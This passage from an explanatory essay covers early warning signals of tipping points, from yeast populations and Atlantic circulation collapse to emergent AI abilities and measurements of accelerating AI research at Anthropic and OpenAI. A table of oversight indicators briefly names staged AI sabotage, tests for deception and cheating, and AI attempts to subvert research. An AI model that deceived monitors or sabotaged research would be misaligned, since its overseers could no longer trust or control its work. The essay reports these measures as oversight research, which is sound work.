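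Natural shocks disturb the population, so an observer only has to keep measuring it. When each shock takes longer to fade, this month's population resembles last month's more closely, so the autocorrelation (the correlation between successive measurements) rises. New shocks also arrive before the old ones have faded, so the variance rises too. If a share ρ of any deviation survives to the next month, the autocorrelation is ρ and the variance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of the monthly shocks. The shocks in this table are the same size in every row.

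| Share of a deviation recovered each month | Autocorrelation | Variance, relative to the shocks | Months for half a disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 20 per cent | 0.80 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 10 per cent | 0.90 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 1 per cent | 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

Lei Dai and colleagues confirmed the effect in laboratory yeast in 2012. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their walls and share the product, so a population that becomes too sparse cannot feed itself and dies out. The researchers diluted some populations more heavily each day than others. Populations closer to collapse had larger and slower fluctuations. Two years earlier, John Drake and Blaine Griffen had gradually cut the food supply of water fleas and detected warning signals up to eight generations before the tipping point.

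### Missing signals and false ones

Some abrupt changes happen without a gradual loss of stability. A large random shock can push a stable system into a different state. Conditions can also change too fast for a system to follow, even if it could have followed the same change made slowly. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) reviewed such cases in *Early warning signals* and concluded that some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first, and that others slow down but never shift.

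A genuine signal can also come too late. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated a simple system whose conditions moved quickly past the tipping point. The variance rose sharply just before the system changed state, long after conditions had passed that point. Lohmann could detect even this rise only by averaging 10,000 simulated histories, whereas an observer of a real system has only one history to measure.

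Records of past collapses make the signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations in constant conditions, so nothing was moving them towards a tipping point. Chance alone wiped out 266 of 1,000 populations. Many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, because a population that collapses by chance must have a quick run of losses, which looks like the slower recovery expected near a tipping point. Anyone who tested the signals only on collapsed populations would have counted these false alarms as successes. Experiments like the one on yeast avoid this problem because researchers also see the populations that survive.

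A warning signal's reliability also depends on how often collapses happen. Suppose a signal appears before 80 per cent of collapses but also in 20 per cent of quiet decades, and one decade in twenty ends in collapse. In 100 decades, four signals will come before a collapse and 19 will be false alarms, so about one signal in six will be correct. Kuhn's crises were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate these rates.

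### When will the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Warming and meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. The weakened current then brings less salt, which makes the northern water lighter still. Because of this feedback, many scientists think the circulation could collapse.

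Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, went further and estimated a date for the collapse. Instruments have measured the current continuously only since 2004, so they used sea temperatures in the northern North Atlantic since 1870, adjusted for global warming, as a stand-in. They assumed the most familiar kind of tipping point, near which the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to it. If conditions worsen steadily, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point.

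Their line started in 1924 and reached zero in 2057. A second method, which makes fuller use of the data, gave 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109. They acknowledged that the uncertainty would be larger if the model was wrong. The estimate also depended heavily on the adjustment for global warming. They had subtracted twice the global average temperature, and when they checked the result by subtracting it only once, the estimate moved from 2065 to 2123.

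In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024), Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues tried the second method on simulated data from a system that cannot tip, and it produced a tipping date every time. They also found that the predicted date depended heavily on how researchers had filled the gaps in old temperature records, because gap-filling alters the variance. With another standard dataset, the Ditlevsens' measure gave a collapse date after 3000, and one alternative measure of the circulation gave a date beyond 4700. Allowing for known errors in the data gave a range from 2050 to never.

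This is a convincing case against the date but not against the warning itself, because Ben-Yami and colleagues still found significant signs that the circulation had lost stability. Detecting a loss of stability takes fewer assumptions than predicting when a collapse will happen, which requires assuming that there will be a collapse and that the forces behind it will keep changing as before.

Other attempts have not settled the matter. Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, estimated that the circulation would tip between 2040 and 2065. That agrees with the Ditlevsens' estimate, but Ben-Yami and colleagues argue that similar uncertainties affect any date extrapolated from historical records. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that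 AMOC is on tipping course*, replaced variance with a physical quantity, the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. They concluded that the circulation is heading towards a tipping point.

The shortage of data is severe. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years' warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The speed of warming may matter as well as its amount, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026). If so, there may be no fixed temperature threshold to forecast. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tested the usual indicators on a simplified Atlantic model under fast change and found that they tended to flag runs that never tipped, while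 a newer method did better.

In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the evidence on the Atlantic Ocean circulation. In *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report broad agreement that the circulation will weaken and that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. The experts disagreed about whether the circulation has already weakened.

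Climate models do not resolve the dispute. Critics long suspected them of making the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) too stable, but Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, now ask whether the latest models make it too fragile. Under the highest emissions, the deep circulation shuts down in every model run to 2300. Deep mixing of the northern ocean stops within 20 to 30 years, and the shutdown then takes perhaps 50 to 100 years, so even a correct date would be ambiguous unless the forecaster specified whether it referred to the end of mixing or the completed shutdown.

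The form of the change is uncertain too. Lohmann points out that critical slowing down shows that a system is losing stability but not what state will replace the old one. The circulation might stop in one region and continue in another, and in simulations the Greenland ice sheet has several stable states between intact and gone. Scientists need a realistic model of the system to predict the outcome, even though the statistical signals were meant to avoid that need.

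### Oscillations before a blow-up

Critical slowing down applies to systems that are losing a steady state. Didier Sornette, co-author of the 2052 forecast from growth curves, proposed a different precursor for systems heading for a blow-up date. He and his colleagues looked for it in breaking materials and in stock markets before crashes. The idea is that the accelerating curve carries a ripple whose waves get shorter by a constant factor:

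*x*(*t*) = *A* + *B*(*t*₀ − *t*)ᵐ × [1 + *C* cos(ω log(*t*₀ − *t*) + φ)]

Here *t*₀ is the blow-up date, and the cosine term is the ripple. Sornette called the ripple log-periodic because it repeats in the logarithm of the time remaining. It can arise when a system's behaviour repeats at scales separated by a fixed ratio.

In principle, three peaks are enough to calculate the date of a blow-up. If they come in 1990, 2010 and 2020, each gap is half the one before, and the remaining gaps add up to ten years, which puts the blow-up in 2030. But if noise shifts the middle peak to 2012, the same calculation gives about 2025, and if noise shifts it to 2008, the calculation gives 2044. The formula also has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many wiggly curves that are not heading for a blow-up.

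*The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how large the log-periodic ripple would be in an intelligence explosion. Its model has the structure such ripples require, since every improvement speeds up all later ones by the same factor. If each improvement doubles capability, the ripple in the average rate of improvement is about 3 parts in 10¹⁵, far too small to detect. It reaches 11 per cent only if each improvement makes progress ten times as fast, which in this model means multiplying capability by about 370. Even then, the ripple appears in an average over many simulated histories aligned by their blow-up dates, whereas an observer has only one history and doesn't know its blow-up date. The result does not refute Sornette's work on markets, but it gives little reason to look for log-periodic ripples in AI progress.

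### Sudden gains in AI models

AI models also show abrupt changes. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, which are absent in small language models and present in large ones. By their definition, quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), nobody can predict these abilities "by simply extrapolating the performance improvements on smaller-scale models".

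Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump may come from the way researchers score the models. If a task has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only when every digit is right, raising its accuracy on each digit from 50 to 70, 90 and 99 per cent raises its score from 0.1 to 3, 35 and 90 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such jumps become smooth, predictable curves when researchers use a continuous measure instead.

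This explains a good deal, but somebody who needs a correct ten-digit answer still sees a jump. Forecasters should look for an underlying quantity that changes smoothly, as rocket speeds did before the first transatlantic missile. Scoring may not account for all the abruptness. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature models and argues that they parallel those in large ones.

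Researchers have since tried to predict the jumps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarizes three approaches. Du and colleagues found that abilities often appear when a model's error in predicting text falls below a threshold, whatever the model's size. Hu and colleagues had small models try the same problem many times so that they could measure very low success rates. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly fail all of the first hundred, so its early progress doesn't show up on an ordinary test. Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller model size, and used the shift to estimate the size at which it would appear without that training.

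The most carefully tested forecasts are in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) and cover a single ability, continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Language models learn this fairly suddenly, after forming a simpler circuit that attends to the previous word or symbol. In 30 small models that differed only in their random starting values, the circuit appeared about 975 training steps before the ability, which emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Tracking the model's overall error gave only about 50 steps' warning. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and tested it on 20 new models with different settings. In 19 of them, the ability emerged within the forecast interval.

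Howe looked for weaknesses in the rule and found some. In an artificial language where the precursor was useful for another reason, the precursor appeared in all ten models that could not develop the ability. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the ability itself, gave no false alarms in that language. The 975-step gap more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of data per step). The signal's relative timing varied less, with the first valid signal coming about 84 per cent of the way to the ability. These results apply to small models and to abilities whose precursors researchers already understand, so the method would not reveal an ability that nobody had thought to look for.

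### Could an intelligence explosion give a warning?

At least one kind of runaway process takes longer to settle after a disturbance as it nears its threshold. In a nuclear pile where each reaction causes *k* others on average, one initial reaction produces a chain of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), reactions. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The chain also takes longer to die away as *k* approaches 1. Fermi's team could follow this trend as they added layers to the pile.

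The equations for AI research imply a similar warning sign. If AI does all the research and *r* is below 1, a one-off doubling of research effort from outside, such as a purchase of chips, eventually produces 1/(1 − *r*) doublings in total. If *r* rose gradually towards 1, a company could in principle notice that each purchase had a larger and longer-lasting effect than the last.

But *r* may not rise gradually. It could already be above 1, in which case the explosion would start once AI took over enough of the work, which could happen within a year or two. Fermi's team could also pause after each layer, whereas AI companies change their chips, staff, data and algorithms all at once. Technology also has no steady level to return to after a shock, so an observer would have to study fluctuations in its growth rate, which is itself changing.

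The records of AI progress are also too short. The Ditlevsens measured variance over periods of about 50 years, roughly 150 times as long as a typical fluctuation lasted in their model. A shock to AI progress probably lasts at least as long as a large training run, or about three months. Even with three-month shocks, an equally precise measurement would need nearly 40 years of data, and the AI industry has changed radically in the past ten years.

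Warning signs are more promising for single AI abilities, because researchers can train small models repeatedly and look inside them. To count false alarms, Howe built 33 models in which the ability being studied could not form. Nobody can run this kind of test for an intelligence explosion, because it would require AI industries in which an explosion is impossible. The false-alarm rate of any warning sign for an explosion will therefore be unknown when the sign first appears.

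## Measuring acceleration inside AI companies

An intelligence explosion would probably begin inside the companies that build AI, because they use new systems for research before anyone else has access. Without a reliable statistical warning sign, observers could measure whether AI research is speeding up. AI companies already publish some relevant figures, and in the autumn of 2026 METR spent eleven weeks inside one of them studying the question.

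### Fourteen indicators

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D) and what the consequences are. They wanted to track both the pace of progress and oversight, by which they mean how well people understand the research and control what comes out of it.

| Indicator | What it would reveal |
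|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work, and whether it improves faster at safety research or at other research |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything |
| Staged sabotage by an AI told to misbehave | How often the company's monitoring catches it |
| Tests for deception, cheating and sabotage | How much oversight the systems need |
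| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | The pace of progress in efficiency |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers think AI helps, and how much |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How much judgement people have handed over |
| Automatic logs of researchers' time | What people still do, including checking AI's work |
| Defects in AI-produced work | How many errors get past reviewers |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
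| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people or widening the gaps between them |
| Division of computing between activities | Whether more of it goes to running AI researchers |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much autonomy the company allows |

Each of the fourteen indicators misses something, so they work best in combination. Test scores, for instance, can show that automation is getting closer but not how close it is, because real research takes longer than a test and has vaguer goals.

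Only the fifth indicator directly tracks the pace of progress, and even a large improvement in one year doesn't show acceleration unless it is compared with another year's improvement. Suppose a given score took 100 units of computing in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 25 in 2026. Efficiency doubled each year, so progress was fast but steady. If the 2026 figure were 15 instead, progress would have accelerated.

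Nor does a number on a chart tell anyone when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both report several measures of this kind, but neither has proposed a value at which it would limit automation. (Anthropic does have a threshold for the overall pace of progress, which turned out to be hard to apply.)

### Activity and acceleration

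Chan and colleagues report in their paper on intelligence explosions that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI measured its agents' running time and found that by mid-August they were working 3.1 days for every human workday.

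All of these figures measure activity, which can increase a great deal without much more progress. If AI instantly did 26 days' work on a project that takes 100 days of human work, the project would still take 74 days, so it would go only 1.35 times as fast. On this simple arithmetic, Anthropic's rise from 1 to 26 per cent would speed up research by about a third.

The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the tasks they still do themselves. It could also be smaller. If researchers complete the same 100 tasks as before and use AI for 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, AI's share is again 26 per cent, but the important work goes no faster.

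The share of work done by AI also becomes less informative as it approaches 100 per cent. An increase from 98 to 99 per cent would halve the work left for people and might double the speed of research, but it would hardly show on a chart.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays has a similar weakness, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calls the figure an operational indicator and does not use it as an estimate of research labour or of *r*, the returns to research effort. OpenAI noted that its researchers had more computing power over the same period and that people still had to steer the work.

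Counting output instead of hours doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Another approach is to survey the researchers. Anthropic based a risk report partly on a staff survey. In a May review of the report, METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few participants and too few answer options to capture finer differences, and that its framing could affect the results. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are difficult to get.

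METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides more trustworthy evidence because it is an experiment. It randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study directly measures faster research work, but only on one well-defined task. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

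### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, tried to measure the acceleration of progress. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

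The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

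The result depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Unreleased models also strengthened the evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and no other change in the rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. Someone outside the company would therefore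 have had weaker evidence, and would have had it later.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80 per cent. If the speed-up is a doubling and AI accounts for 80 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues used this figure when they moved their forecasts earlier. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

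AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research, so a new acceleration could have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

The evidence for the 80 per cent is mostly secret. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help rival developers. The missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check this. METR's staff saw much more of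 the evidence than readers can, but were still unsure because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic set a criterion for acceleration in advance. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The policy also requires that AI, rather than growth in computing or some other input, is plausibly the cause.

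Even so, people with access to the same figures disagreed about whether the company had met it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

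In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the report and concluded that the company had already met it.

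A measurement of 1.97 with an uncertainty of several tenths can't show whether the true value is above 2. The crossing date could be July, November or later, depending on which indicator one trusts. Kuhn similarly could date the discovery of oxygen only to a period of a few years. This uncertainty matters more if crossing the threshold triggers something drastic, such as a halt to training, than if it only starts preparations.

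### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two times, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. An AI system's capability depends on the computing used to train it and on the efficiency of its software. If training computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve roughly two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

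Better software in turn comes from researchers and the computing they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so if experimental computing stays on its trend, software progress rises with the square root of research labour. Making that progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required grows over time. She estimates that a speed-up of about tenfold is needed, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

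A tenfold speed-up here means more than having ten times as many staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speed-up serial labour acceleration. AI provides a fourfold acceleration if the company would be equally happy with no AI and employees who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing even a fourfold acceleration at the time.

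Cotra found some support for her figure in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, where staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. The reported speedup had reached about 12 times by October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations of an intelligence explosion separated efficiency from capability, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out one obvious rival cause, faster growth in the computing used for training, but not the other, faster growth in the computing used for experiments.

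Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast as it used to. If labour alone is responsible, it must have grown 5.3-fold relative to its trend. But Tadepalli thinks experimental computing has very probably grown faster than before too, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If experimental computing is at twice its trend, it contributes a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, and labour needs to be only three times its trend. With computing included in this way, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below one half.

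In a software intelligence explosion, the feedback has to continue with a fixed stock of chips. If much of a company's acceleration came from buying more chips, it will slow down when chips or money run short. This is true even if AI was the ultimate cause of the acceleration because it made staff more productive, which led the company to buy the extra chips.

Tadepalli also finds the reported speed-ups of individual researchers hard to believe. By his calculation, if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 91 per cent of its experimental computing, or fire 98 per cent of its researchers, than give AI up. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing, or 40 per cent of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. In Tadepalli's model, this implies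 a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

The trade-off question is clever because it makes people think about what they would lose rather than how busy they feel. But the OpenAI answers measure the gain over an earlier AI model that was already useful, so 1.3 is not directly comparable with 7 or 12. They also come from a different company. METR's pilot study, which compared a newer model with an older one, found a gain of 1.8 times, though on a task that suits AI unusually well. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher than the survey implies, but not much higher.

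Google DeepMind's recovery also suggests that AI assistance is not yet decisive. Six months earlier, its public models had looked far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and many people, including Tadepalli, expected the two leaders' stronger internal models to keep them ahead. The Gemini 4 models then largely closed the public gap, which should have been difficult for a company with weaker assistants if AI assistance were decisive. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

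His objection to forecasts of superintelligence doesn't depend on the size of the speed-up. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Sceptics of early superintelligence mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats top experts at nearly everything. They expect that step to need data from fields where feedback is slow and answers are hard to check, and faster progress on well-specified benchmarks has almost no bearing on whether AI can make it. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that the step is more of the same kind of progress, and no new reason to accept that assumption emerged between October and November.

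This second objection seems right, and it limits what any measurement inside an AI company can establish. But the companies have the data that would largely settle the dispute over experimental computing. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide R&D spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers. The same figures would improve estimates of *r*. To detect the start of an explosion, Chan and colleagues would also want to know the share of research contributions that AI makes and how fast algorithms become more efficient.

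### How soon an ideal observer could tell

Even if AI companies disclosed everything, a few discoveries in quick succession might be luck, because discoveries arrive at irregular intervals. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how many improvements an observer would need to see to tell acceleration from steady growth.

The observer in this calculation has ideal conditions. They see every improvement as it happens and have to decide between two possibilities: either improvements arrive at a constant average rate, or each one makes the next arrive sooner by a known factor. They also know the starting rate. When each improvement has only a small effect on the pace, the number needed is approximately

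*n* = (12*z*²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

Here *z* depends on the error rates the observer will accept, and is 1.645 when the chances of a false alarm and of missing a real acceleration are both 5 per cent. ℓ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement raises the pace. If each improvement doubles capability, this factor is 1.31 on Chan and colleagues' central estimates, so ℓ is 0.27. The formula then gives 7.6, but it is only approximate for such large steps, and a closer calculation gives nine.

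The table applies the test to improvements of different sizes, starting at full automation with a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The last column gives the time before the model's blow-up date that an observer can count on with 95 per cent confidence.

| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Growth in capability by then | Expected time left | Time left with 95 per cent confidence |
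|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | About 130 | 3.6-fold | 10 months (60 per cent of the total) | 9 months |
| 10 per cent | About 30 | 17-fold | 5.6 months (33 per cent) | 4.4 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 1.7 months (9 per cent) | 0.9 months |

When each improvement is a doubling, 17.3 of the expected 19 months pass before the observer can be reasonably sure. Small improvements give an earlier warning because they come much more often and the observer learns something from each one. A company that releases many minor upgrades would therefore be easier to monitor than one that releases a few large ones, even if both progressed equally fast on average.

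The time left has a 95 per cent chance of being at least 2.148 times the expected wait for the next doubling, so a government that needs twelve months to prepare has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months (12/2.148). After nine doublings, the next one takes about twelve days, and the government can count on only 26 days. Even with improvements of 1 per cent, it can count on only nine months, which is not enough.

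So a government that waits for statistical proof after full automation will be too late to prepare. It has to either prepare before it knows whether an explosion is coming or accept weaker evidence. If it tolerates a 20 per cent chance of missing an explosion and a false alarm in one of every five periods of steady growth, it needs about six doublings instead of nine, which leaves nearly four months on average to prepare.

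Unlike the ideal observer, real observers don't know how much each improvement speeds up the next, and they have to infer the improvements from manuscripts, experiments and model releases. Some of this evidence later turns out to be wrong, like the three mathematical manuscripts OpenAI withdrew a day after releasing them.

Measuring inside companies has the advantage that it can start earlier. The calculation begins when AI does all the research, whereas METR measured a faster pace at a company where people still did much of it. But METR's estimate is consistent with either a single doubling of the pace or the start of a continuing acceleration. Ord's point that measurements over a finite period cannot reveal a blow-up date also applies to a year of index scores. A single doubling will look more likely if Anthropic is still progressing at about twice the old rate in the autumn of 2027, and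 a continuing acceleration will look more likely if the rate has doubled again by then.
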